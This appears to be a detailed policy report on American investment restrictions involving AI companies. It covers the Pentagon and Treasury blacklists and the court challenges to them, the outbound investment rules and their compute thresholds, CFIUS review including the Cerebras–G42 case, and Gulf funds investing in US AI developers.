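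The Treasury list is hard to use against the largest companies because a listing forces so many investors to sell at once. American officials considered banning investment in Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in January 2021 but dropped the idea, reportedly because the Treasury feared the effect on markets. Ordinary American savers hold all three companies through funds, which would have had to sell at the same time as other investors.

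### How companies get off a list

Xiaomi, a maker of phones and home electronics, was the first listed company to win in court. The investment ban then applied to companies the Pentagon had named under a 1999 law. The Pentagon named Xiaomi on 14 January 2021, so the ban would have taken effect for the company on 15 March. Xiaomi sued, and on 12 March a federal judge in Washington blocked the listing.

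The Pentagon's case rested mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G and AI and on a state award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received for his service to Chinese socialism. The judge noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that about 500 businesspeople had received the award, including makers of chilli sauce and infant formula. To be listed, Xiaomi also had to be owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military, and the judge read "affiliated" to mean something close to common control. In May the government agreed to remove the company from the list. Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, won a similar court order the same month.

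These defeats led to the current design. The law firm Pillsbury notes that, after several companies had beaten the Pentagon in court, Biden's order gave the Treasury the power to choose names. The order's test is also easier to meet, because officials need to show only that a company has worked in the defence or surveillance technology sector. SenseTime would have struggled to dispute this because it sold surveillance technology. A company on the Treasury list can ask OFAC to reconsider, while one on the Entity List must persuade a committee of several departments, which can add a name by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one.

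The Pentagon sometimes removes names from the 1260H list on its own. In December 2024 it dropped IDG Capital, the venture investor that backed MiniMax, less than a year after listing it. In June 2026 it removed ten companies because they did not operate in the United States. Most companies that want to leave the list have to sue. The Pentagon lost three times in court within two weeks, two months after WilmerHale wrote in June 2026 that it had successfully defended its use of the list.

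The first defeat concerned WuXi AppTec, which makes drugs for other firms. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that on 7 August Judge James Boasberg found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient. One was that a fund linked to a state aircraft maker owned 5.32 percent of the company. That figure was really the share of the fund's assets invested in WuXi, and WuXi put the fund's stake at about 0.001 percent, according to the Chinese newspaper report *药明康德挑战1260H认定获得“阶段性胜利”，美国当地法院批准初步禁令申请* (陈, 2026). The Pentagon took WuXi off the list in November, and its Hong Kong shares rose about 6 percent that day. The Pentagon kept the right to list it again, according to the Chinese state media report *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026).

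The other two rulings came from the federal appeals court in Washington and bind the Pentagon more widely. The D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) concerned the world's largest drone maker. The judges accepted that DJI received state assistance because China's state planner, the NDRC, had recognised it as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". More than 1,600 centres held that status, so many Chinese technology companies would count as receiving assistance. But the law also requires that a company contribute to China's defence industry, and the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of that point. The lower court could not substitute its own reasons.

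Four days later, the D.C. Circuit held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon must warn a company before listing it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The Pentagon had objected that a warned company might hide its ownership or move assets into new entities. The court said the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew it was a target, would do this. The court left both DJI and Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered.

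### Alibaba and Baidu on the 1260H list

*An Updated 1260H List*, an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, counted 134 names on the 1260H list in 2025. The Pentagon posted a longer version in February 2026 and withdrew it without explanation. On 8 June it published a nearly identical one with 65 additions, including Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. The new parent companies did not include any independent model developers, such as DeepSeek or MiniMax.

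The Pentagon gave brief reasons for naming Alibaba and Baidu. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as an indirect affiliation with the body that supervises China's state-owned companies, and projects with the industry ministry that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. In 2024 Congress widened the legal definition of a Chinese military company to cover affiliation with the supervisory body, so Alibaba cannot simply repeat Xiaomi's argument. It could still win if the Pentagon's evidence is as weak as it was for WuXi.

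Alibaba sued in June and denies any military ties. On 26 October a judge granted it a narrower victory, an injunction against a law that denies Pentagon contracts to companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed firm. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) cites a source who said Alibaba had fired dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the listing. Alibaba remains on the list but can now hire lobbyists who also represent contractors.

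On 22 June, China's commerce and finance ministries announced restrictions on 56 American entities, apparently in retaliation. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) gives the American list from June as the likely reason.

For investors, the main danger of a 1260H listing is that it leads to further restrictions. The COINS Act, the December 2025 law on outbound investment, requires the president to report to Congress within two years on whether companies on the 1260H list also belong on the Treasury's list. WilmerHale points out that being added would matter most for companies whose shares trade in the United States, such as Alibaba and Baidu. A proposed Treasury rule on outbound investment would also turn a 1260H listing into a ban.

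### Lists or sector-wide rules

A government can instead restrict investment in every company that does a certain kind of work, as the outbound investment rule does. Investors then have to find out what a company does, while with a list they only have to look up its name. Lists are also faster. One Treasury announcement disrupted SenseTime's IPO, whereas the outbound rule took effect about 17 months after the executive order that led to it.

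The Hesai ruling makes it harder for the government to act quickly, because it must now notify companies before adding them to the 1260H list unless it can show a specific need not to. The ruling covers only that list, but Hesai's lawyer thinks it could affect similar ones. If the Treasury also had to warn companies, SenseTime might have finished its IPO before the ban was announced. However, the WuXi case suggests that when officials don't hear from a company first, they make mistakes that it could have quickly corrected.

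Because a list names specific companies, a company can avoid it by moving its business into an affiliate with another name, which the Treasury then has to find and list. New companies are also outside the ban until they are listed. Yan Junjie, a former SenseTime vice-president, founded MiniMax around the time the Treasury listed SenseTime, and the ban on SenseTime's shares did not apply to MiniMax's later private funding rounds. Lists work better against established companies with public shares.

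## American limits on investing in foreign AI developers

Under the outbound investment rule, Americans may freely buy private stakes in some Chinese AI developers, must report stakes in others to the Treasury, and may not invest in the rest. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to drop these distinctions and ban private stakes in nearly all Chinese AI developers.

### What is in force and what is only proposed

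President Biden started the programme on 9 August 2023 with an executive order on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. After asking the public for comments twice, the US Department of the Treasury issued the detailed regulation, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). Lawyers call it Part 850, after its place in the federal code. It took effect on 2 January 2025 and still applies.

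The programme rested on an executive order, so any later president could have ended it. Congress gave it a basis in statute with the COINS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. The act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the three sectors already covered, and added Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the list of countries. Its provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. Pillsbury notes that Congress gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations, so the final rule is due by 13 March 2027.

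The US Department of the Treasury published its draft rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), on 22 October 2026 and set a comment deadline of 7 December. The draft, known as Part 851, adds biotechnology, which Congress had not named, and calls AI systems "super intelligence systems", in line with the president's September order. According to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), the new rules would not be retroactive, and Part 850 stays in force until the Treasury finishes them. American investors therefore still have to follow Part 850 in December 2026, and the Treasury could still soften the ban on AI investments.

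### Whom the rule binds and what it covers

Both versions bind "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised in the United States (including their foreign branches), and anyone physically in the country. They do not bind the Chinese company or its other investors, so a Saudi fund, for example, can still buy the shares.

A US venture firm cannot get around the rule by investing through a fund in the Cayman Islands, because it must take all reasonable steps to stop banned deals by any foreign entity it controls. It controls a fund if it is the general partner, which runs the fund, or the investment adviser. The rule also applies to Americans who work for foreign investors. An American director of a Singapore fund, for example, may not approve a deal that the rule would forbid to an American, but the fund can still do the deal if she stays out of the negotiations,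 the paperwork and the vote. Part 851 would also require her to report any deal she directed if an American investor would have to report it, according to *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows Chinese investment.

Part 850 covers an investment only if the company receiving the money has a connection to China and works on a listed technology. A company counts as Chinese if it is organised, headquartered or mainly managed in China, if the Chinese government controls it, or if Chinese people or companies own at least half of it. MiniMax's Cayman parent counts because its headquarters are in Shanghai. A foreign holding company also counts if Chinese companies account for more than half of its revenue, profit, capital spending or operating costs, so a developer that moves its parent to Singapore is still covered if it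 spends most of its budget in Beijing.

Covered deals include buying shares, making loans that can turn into shares or give the lender a board seat, forming joint ventures and setting up new operations in China. Converting a loan into shares can count as another covered deal, so one investment may need two reports. The rule does not cover ordinary bank loans, licences or supply contracts. It does cover a pension fund that joins a foreign venture fund as a limited partner, with no say in running it, under two conditions. The pension fund must know that the venture fund will probably invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies, and the venture fund must then do so.

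### What an investor has to know

An investor's duties depend on what it knows about the company, but the Treasury defines knowledge broadly. Knowledge includes awareness that something is very probably true, as well as facts the investor would have learned from "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". When the Treasury judges an inquiry, it considers what the investor asked, which contractual assurances it obtained, whether it checked public and commercial databases, and whether it ignored warning signs such as evasive answers.

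A fund buying into a developer of language models would have to ask how much computing power was used to train them and have the founders guarantee the answer in the contract. Refusal by the founders is a warning sign. If the fund learns after closing that the answer was false, it has 30 days to tell the Treasury, which can still decide that the fund should have known earlier.

People outside the company cannot easily check such answers, and the Treasury does not plan to publish a list of covered companies for now. Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) describes a new process under the COINS Act for investors to ask the Treasury for confidential feedback on a deal they are considering. The Treasury's announcement of the draft, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), describes that feedback as non-binding,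 so a fund could follow it and still face a penalty.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, sets the penalties. The civil maximum is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, $377,700 in 2025, whichever is higher. Wilful violations are crimes that carry up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also force the investor to sell, so a fund that wrongly bought a $10 million stake could owe $20 million and have to sell the stake. Investors who report their own violations can expect some credit. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposal keeps the same civil maximum and the power to force a sale.

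### The exception for traded shares

The most important exception is for shares that trade on an exchange or over the counter, in any country. An American can buy shares of MiniMax in Hong Kong today no matter how large its models are, and could still do so under Part 851. The exception does not apply if the purchase gives the buyer rights beyond those of an ordinary minority shareholder, such as a board seat. The exception also covers purchases through index and mutual funds.

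Shares bought in an IPO are harder to classify, because investors commit to buy them before trading starts. Part 850 dates a purchase from when the buyer first receives any interest or right. On the text alone, an investor who receives shares once they are trading seems to fit the exception for publicly traded securities, while one who bought them from the company in a last private round a month earlier does not. Cornerstone investors are in between, because the rule also covers rights to acquire shares, and their contracts give them such rights before the IPO.

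The Treasury issued seven more answers to common questions on 23 December 2025, partly to clarify this exception, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026). Freshfields' *New Outbound Investment Legislation and FAQs* describes the result as largely the status quo for investors and says the answers may have made some points more ambiguous. A cautious American fund can avoid the uncertainty by waiting for the first day of trading and buying from another shareholder at the market price, but the developer then gets none of that money.

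The Treasury's list of military-industrial companies restricts American investment only in their publicly traded securities. Part 850 also restricts private investment. Since January 2025, Americans have not been allowed to join a private funding round of a company on that list, such as SenseTime, if it does any work the rule covers.

Under the American rule, limited partners may put up to $2 million into a foreign fund, or more if the fund promises by contract not to use their money for banned deals. An American buyer may also take over a company completely if the purchase removes all its Chinese owners and leaves the company outside the rule. This exception left room for deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, which Beijing then blocked. The Treasury can also exempt a deal it considers in the national interest.

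The draft Part 851 would keep most of these exceptions, according to a guide from the trade publication Inside BCI, *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026). It would also exempt payments that investors promised to funds under binding contracts before the final rule takes effect.

### How Part 850 sorts AI developers

Under Part 850, a model's purpose and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) determine whether an investor may proceed.

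| | Investor must report the deal | Investor may not do the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developer designed the system for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use among other uses, or intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Developer designed the system only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends it for such use |
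| Training compute | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences |
| Company's status | Not on the US lists named in the rule | On the Entity List, the Treasury's military-industrial list or certain others, and doing any work that the rule covers |

The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. To see what it means in practice, take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 at the precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so assume they reach 35 percent of that speed. Together they then perform

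10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^18 operations a second.

At this rate, the chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 33 days and 10^23, the threshold for reporting, in about eight hours. A start-up with only 100 chips would need 33 days to reach 10^23.

How American rules treat a venture fund's investment in a Chinese AI developer can depend on the size of the developer's model. This is true, for example, when an American fund buys a stake in a private round and the developer makes a general chatbot, has no military customers and is not on any American list.

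| Operations used in training | Time on the 10,000 chips | Part 850, in force | Part 851, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^22 | 2.4 hours | No restriction and no report | Ban |
| 5 × 10^23 | About 40 hours | Fund may invest and must report within 30 days of closing | Ban |
| 2 × 10^25 | 66 days | Ban | Ban |

The result under Part 850 can also depend on the model's intended use and whether the developer is on a restricted list. If the company intended the smallest model to control robots, the fund would have to report the deal, and if it intended the model to pick targets for drones, the fund could not invest at all. In the middle case, the investment would be banned if the developer were on the Entity List, as Zhipu is. The fund could still invest in the developer of the smallest chatbot if that developer were listed, because the lists only matter for a company that already does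 something the rule covers.

A fund that invested today in the developer of the smallest model would not have to sell its stake when Part 851 took effect. It probably could not join the next funding round, though, because that would be a new purchase. Venture funds usually want to keep investing in their most successful companies, so the proposal may already be deterring some of them.

### Why the Treasury wants to drop the thresholds

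In 2024 the Treasury considered applying its investment rules to the whole AI sector but decided against it. It wrote that doing so would cost American investors and the economy much more, and that it wanted to avoid including AI meant only for commercial or civilian use. It also promised to review periodically whether the compute thresholds still worked.

Two years later it has concluded that they do not. Rhodium Group attributes the change to a recognition that AI is moving too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. DeepSeek's V3 is an example of the difficulty. The company reported in December 2024 that the final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800. At the same speed and utilisation as above, that is about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the threshold for a ban. V3 was the basis for R1, the model that caused American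 technology shares to fall sharply in January 2025. If DeepSeek had been selling shares, an American fund could have bought some under Part 850 as long as it reported the purchase.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time, because better training methods let strong models stay below it while cheaper computing pushes more ordinary models above it. The Treasury could change the number every year, but it would have to guess how much progress the next year would bring. It would still depend on founders to report how much compute they had used.

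The flat ban removes that question but covers far more companies. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) says that the ban would apply to investments in any covered Chinese company that develops any "super intelligence system". Rhodium Group reads the definition as including anything that runs on a model, from agent software to humanoid robots, self-driving cars and drones. Part 850's definition of an AI system was very broad, but the tests of purpose and compute narrowed it. Without them, American venture funds could be barred from investing in a company that trains a small model to route parcels, just as they would be for one that trains a frontier model. Wiley's lawyers call the draft's changes to the covered technologies "modest", which is hard to reconcile with its treatment of AI.

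The ban would also deprive the Treasury of information. In 2024 it valued reports from investors because they would reveal investment trends and help it improve the rule. Reports on AI deals would mostly stop because the new rule would have no report-only category for AI. The ban would also cover AI deals of any size, since the draft's $50,000 minimum applies only to deals that investors have to report. An engineer in California who put $5,000 into a former classmate's AI start-up in Shenzhen would break the law.

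### The record so far and the Benchmark inquiry

In the programme's first 21 months, the Treasury received about 100 reports of chip and AI investments, or about 57 a year, from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. To estimate compliance costs when it wrote the rule, the Treasury had assumed up to 318 reports a year, which it called a theoretical maximum. Some of the gap must come from that assumption, which treated every potentially covered deal as reportable. Americans may also have invested less in China, or failed to report some deals. The number of reports alone is not enough to separate these explanations.

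The Treasury says it has closely monitored unreported or possibly banned investments. It mentions no fine or forced sale in its summary of the 21 months. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, said he expects the new rules to be more "enforcement-minded" (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

The best-known test of Part 850 was a $75 million investment in Manus, which makes AI agents. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led the investment in the spring of 2025, and the news site Semafor reported in May that the Treasury was examining it.

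It was doubtful whether Part 850 covered Manus, which built its agents on other companies' models. Under Part 850, a company that builds a product on someone else's model develops an AI system only if it designs or substantially modifies the model. One of the founders had said that Manus used Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen that it had fine-tuned, or trained further for its own purposes. It was debatable whether fine-tuning was a substantial modification and whose training compute would count. Coverage was also doubtful because Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. After the move, the Treasury struggled to justify its review, according to Rhodium Group. The inquiry does not seem to have led to a penalty.

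The proposal would resolve both doubts in favour of covering a company like Manus. Agent software would count as a super intelligence system. A company would also count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China, wherever its managers were based, or if a Chinese person or organisation could direct its management through votes, contracts or other means. Part 850 applies that last test only to the Chinese government, and otherwise requires Chinese ownership of at least half. Rhodium Group thinks the wider definition is probably meant to prevent another case like Manus.

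The new test of control could cover companies with few ties to China. If a Chinese citizen living in London founded an AI company there and kept most of the voting power, American funds might be unable to invest in it, even if it had no staff or customers in China. Chinese founders who go abroad partly to raise American money would find it harder to do so. Part 850 exempts Chinese citizens who are also permanent residents of the United States.

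### Whether know-how travels with the money

The Treasury's main argument for the rule is that American investments are "often more valuable than their capital alone". Investors also bring prestige, management help, introductions to skilled staff and customers, and easier access to further funding. A partner at a well-known venture firm may persuade an engineer to leave a large company for a start-up, or warn the founders about a mistake that another of the firm's companies has made. On this view, the United States should care who invests, even when a Chinese developer could raise as much money elsewhere.

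The exceptions fit this argument well because they cover investors who give the company no advice, such as a person who buys its shares on the Hong Kong exchange or a limited partner with $2 million in a large fund. An investor who gains influence, for instance through a board seat, loses the exception for traded shares, because know-how can also reach the company through that influence.

Supporters of the rule often make a different argument, that the money itself matters. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". If that is right, the exceptions are much harder to defend. Traded shares are the largest pool of capital that Americans could supply, and an active market for them helps a developer sell new ones. Anyone who wants to deny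 Chinese developers money should probably want to close that market to Americans too. The Treasury has avoided doing so because bans on large listed companies force index funds to sell, as the list of military-industrial companies showed.

Opponents reply that other investors will step in. The Treasury accepted in 2024 that investors from other countries, including some that are not American allies, might replace Americans in the banned deals, but said it could not quantify this. The objection is strong against the argument that the limits deny foreign developers money, and weaker against the argument that they deny them know-how, since a Gulf sovereign fund may have plenty of money but fewer people who have built AI companies.

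American investors' know-how may be replaceable too. Chinese venture investors have been backing technology companies for more than twenty years, many of them in firms that began as branches of American ones. Sequoia Capital separated from its Chinese business, now called HongShan, in 2023, and HongShan kept its partners and their contacts. An American investor was probably more useful to a Chinese start-up in 2005 than it would be to MiniMax or Moonshot AI now. Chinese developers may still lack help with selling abroad and hiring from American laboratories. Nobody seems to have measured how much lacking this help affects the quality of a model, and the Treasury called the rule's security benefits difficult to quantify.

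The Treasury expected lawyers and managers to spend 60 to 100 hours on compliance for each deal, at $221 to $290 an hour. That comes to between $13,000 and $29,000, which is little next to a stake worth tens of millions of dollars. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, expects the new rule to require "more substantial compliance programs". A flat ban would be cheaper to follow in some ways, because funds would no longer need to ask about training compute or intended uses. But they would need to ask every Chinese company whether it develops any AI, and most technology companies now do.

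Rhodium Group warns that foreign firms may come to see American staff as a liability, since each American executive would have to stay out of banned deals and personally report others. It expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar controls, partly to stop European companies from making deals that are off limits to their American competitors.

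## American review of foreign shareholders in AI companies

The outbound rule controls American investment in Chinese developers. The US government reviews foreign investment in American AI companies through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency committee chaired by the Treasury. CFIUS mostly considers what a foreign shareholder could learn or decide inside the company, and it can often accept the investment if the shareholder gives up the rights that came with it.

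### Which stakes the committee can review

For most of its history, CFIUS could act only when a foreign buyer gained control of an American business. A Chinese fund could therefore buy a tenth of a start-up, put someone on its board and often face no review. Congress closed this gap in August 2018 with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), and the main rules under it took effect in February 2020.

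CFIUS can now review a foreign investor's minority stake of any size in a business that works with critical technologies, runs critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data. It can do so only if the investor gains a board seat, the right to nominate a director or send an observer, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. A Qatari fund that bought 1 percent of a chip designer and sent an observer to board meetings would come under the rule, but a fund that bought 8 percent with none of these rights usually would not.

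Chip designers clearly work with critical technologies, which are mostly items that need an export licence. Developers of language models are a less certain case. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but it later said it would not enforce the rule. The law may still cover a developer because of its data, since it applies to businesses that hold health or financial details on more than a million people, and a popular chatbot probably collects those.

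Notifying CFIUS is usually voluntary. Companies must file at least 30 days before closing if a foreign government holds 49 percent or more of an investor that is buying at least 25 percent of the votes in a covered business. They must also file if the business makes critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor, and the investor gains control or one of the rights above. The penalty for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A state fund that buys 2 percent of a model developer, with no special rights, would normally meet neither test.

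Many companies file voluntarily because CFIUS can review a deal years after it closes but normally cannot reopen one it has cleared.

### Timetable and conditions

The parties can send CFIUS a short declaration, which it must assess within 30 days, or a full notice. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days, which CFIUS can follow with a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, 15 more days. If the committee refers the case to the president, he then has 15 days to decide. These periods total at most 120 days, but cases can last much longer because the review starts only when CFIUS accepts the notice as complete, and parties who run out of time can withdraw and file again.

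CFIUS can block a deal or attach conditions to it, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal* (2026). The companies usually sign an agreement to keep the investor away from source code or chip designs, end its board rights, appoint a government-approved security officer, or pay an outside monitor. Only the president can formally prohibit a deal, and courts cannot review his judgment of the security risk. Companies rarely let a case get that far. In 2023 the Biden administration reportedly made Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, sell its shares in Rain AI, a small Californian chip start-up, after a CFIUS review.

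### Cerebras and G42

In May 2024 Cerebras, a Californian company that makes AI chips, agreed to sell 22.9 million shares to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, for $335 million, or $14.66 a share. That would have given G42 about a seventh of the company. As a customer, G42 also provided more than 80 percent of Cerebras's revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). The agreement let G42 buy more shares at a 17.5 percent discount if it bought between $500 million and $5 billion of additional products and services.

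American officials had worried about G42 for some time because of its ties to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. G42 had to cut those ties and sign a security agreement with the US government before Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it in 2024, according to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025).

Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS of the share sale in July 2024. In September they changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, argued that CFIUS had no authority to review such shares, and asked to withdraw the notice, but CFIUS kept the case open. The argument was weaker than it sounds because an investor without votes can still have access to technical information, and G42 was running a large share of all the machines Cerebras had sold.

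Cerebras published its IPO documents on 30 September 2024. Access IPOs, an investor website, had expected it to list in late October and raise between $750 million and $1 billion. On 8 October Reuters reported that the CFIUS review would probably delay the listing. The change of administration slowed the review further. In March 2025 Cerebras executives were still waiting for the White House to fill key posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025).

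The case ended on 27 March 2025. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a later version of its IPO documents, sets out the terms. G42 would leave the existing share agreement and, if it still wanted to invest, sign a new one for non-voting shares only. The companies would also remove the price and volume commitments from G42's supply contract. Based on these promises, CFIUS let them withdraw the notice. Four days later, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues". Some of the press treated this as approval, but a withdrawn notice, unlike an approval, does not protect a deal from later review.

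G42 never bought the shares. The sale had not closed by 15 April 2025, after which either side could cancel it. Cerebras had good reason to let the deadline pass, because it would have sold the shares for less than half of the $30.56 at which it valued them by the end of 2024. It removed G42 from the share agreement later in 2025, and the discount option and the supply contract also ended. The collapse of the sale produced an accounting gain of $363 million, without which Cerebras would have reported a loss for 2025.

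Cerebras had little trouble finding other investors. It raised $1.1 billion privately in September and October 2025, withdrew its first IPO application at about that time, and raised another $1 billion in January 2026. It filed publicly again on 17 April 2026. On 13 May it sold 30 million shares at $185 each and raised $5.6 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems prices upsized IPO at $185* (2026). The IPO came about 19 months later than planned, but the CFIUS case accounts for only the first six of those months. After that, Cerebras was free to list but raised money privately instead.

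The review cost G42 far more, because the shares it had agreed to buy for $335 million would have been worth $4.2 billion at the IPO price. G42 did get a smaller stake. In December 2025 Cerebras gave it the right to buy 1.86 million non-voting shares for a cent each, in effect a discount on G42's equipment purchases. G42 bought the shares in January, and they were worth about $344 million at the IPO price. They gain a vote only if G42 sells them to an unrelated buyer.

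The review did little to reduce Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi. Customers in the United Arab Emirates still provided a large majority of its revenue in 2025. At the end of that year, an Abu Dhabi university with links to G42 owed 78 percent of all the money customers owed Cerebras. A customer that important can influence a company without owning any shares. The government deals with that risk mainly through export licences, which require Cerebras and its Emirati customers to prevent diversion of the machines. Cerebras has since signed a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, which should reduce its dependence on G42 more than the CFIUS review did.

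### A fast track for allied money

President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy in February 2025, while CFIUS was still reviewing the Cerebras case. The same memorandum ordered reviews of Chinese companies' audits. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) describes the policy as increasing scrutiny of investment from China while encouraging investors from allied and partner countries that avoid partnering with American adversaries. Pillsbury notes that this encouragement explicitly extends to sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, and that the policy names advanced technology as a field for them. The memorandum also welcomes passive stakes from every country and favors conditions that a company can complete by a set date over open-ended monitoring.

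In May 2025 the Treasury announced the Known Investor Program, which would let investors give CFIUS information about themselves before they have a deal to file, so that officials could start checking early. In February 2026 it published draft criteria and asked for comments by 18 March. The criteria do not name favoured countries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Investors would need a record of dealing with CFIUS, a clean history of compliance, and few ties to adversary countries in their ownership, management, staff and supply chains.

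The fast track for foreign investment was not in general use in 2026. In September, Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge, described it as a pilot that should open early in 2027 (The National, *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year*, 2026).

If the Treasury keeps these criteria, the programme will favour large funds that invest in the United States often. Abu Dhabi's older state funds probably have the necessary record, while an investor with G42's history might struggle to qualify. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raises the harder problem that an investor from a friendly country may itself have an owner from an unfriendly one. CFIUS once flagged a German company's bid for another German company with American operations, because a Chinese investment firm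 owned the bidder. Checking an investor in advance could catch this, but only if the investor's owners don't change between the check and the deal.

### Gulf funds in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Gulf states became shareholders in the leading American AI developers within about two years. The most active investor is MGX, a technology fund that Abu Dhabi set up in March 2024 with G42 and the state fund Mubadala as founding partners. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024. In December 2024 it invested in Elon Musk's xAI, alongside state funds from Qatar and Oman and the Saudi firm Kingdom Holding. Humain, a Saudi state AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. When SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, Humain's stake became SpaceX shares.

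Anthropic was the most reluctant to take Gulf money. When administrators of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A Mubadala company bought the largest part, about $500 million of non-voting shares. In a July 2025 staff memo that Wired published, chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic would seek money from the Emirates and Qatar. He wanted purely financial investment that gave those governments no leverage, but he admitted that the hope of more money in later rounds could give them some. Qatar's fund invested that September, and MGX helped lead a round in February 2026.

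The public knows little about what limits, if any, the government put on these stakes, because the law requires CFIUS to keep its cases confidential. The visible limits come from the companies' own rules. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors. At xAI, Musk's control left other shareholders with little say. SpaceX also does classified work, which the Pentagon requires companies to shield from foreign owners.

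Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the IPO application it filed on 26 October, describes the most elaborate arrangement. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects the majority of the board. Strategic business partners hold most of a class of non-voting shares. A foreign fund with ordinary shares therefore could not outvote the founders on those matters, even with every other shareholder's support.

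These arrangements restrict American investors as much as foreign ones, and they do not cover everything CFIUS looks at, since a shareholder with no votes could still receive technical briefings under a side agreement. Once Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, any foreign fund that is not under sanctions will be able to buy them, and CFIUS would normally have no reason to review the purchase unless the fund gained control or special access.

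### Influence and funding

CFIUS has real power over the terms on which foreigners own part of an American AI company, as G42 discovered, but much less over whether the company gets funded. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion that Anthropic has raised and $131 billion that it still holds. Losing a Gulf investor's billion or two would hardly matter to a company with that much money.

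Amodei's memo is the best evidence on the other side. In 2025 he thought that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (EconoTimes, 2026) later reported a single private round of $65 billion. But Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, so it will need much more than it has now. If American investors became less willing to invest in AI, Gulf funds would be harder to replace, and CFIUS would have more influence over the companies' budgets as well as their shareholders.

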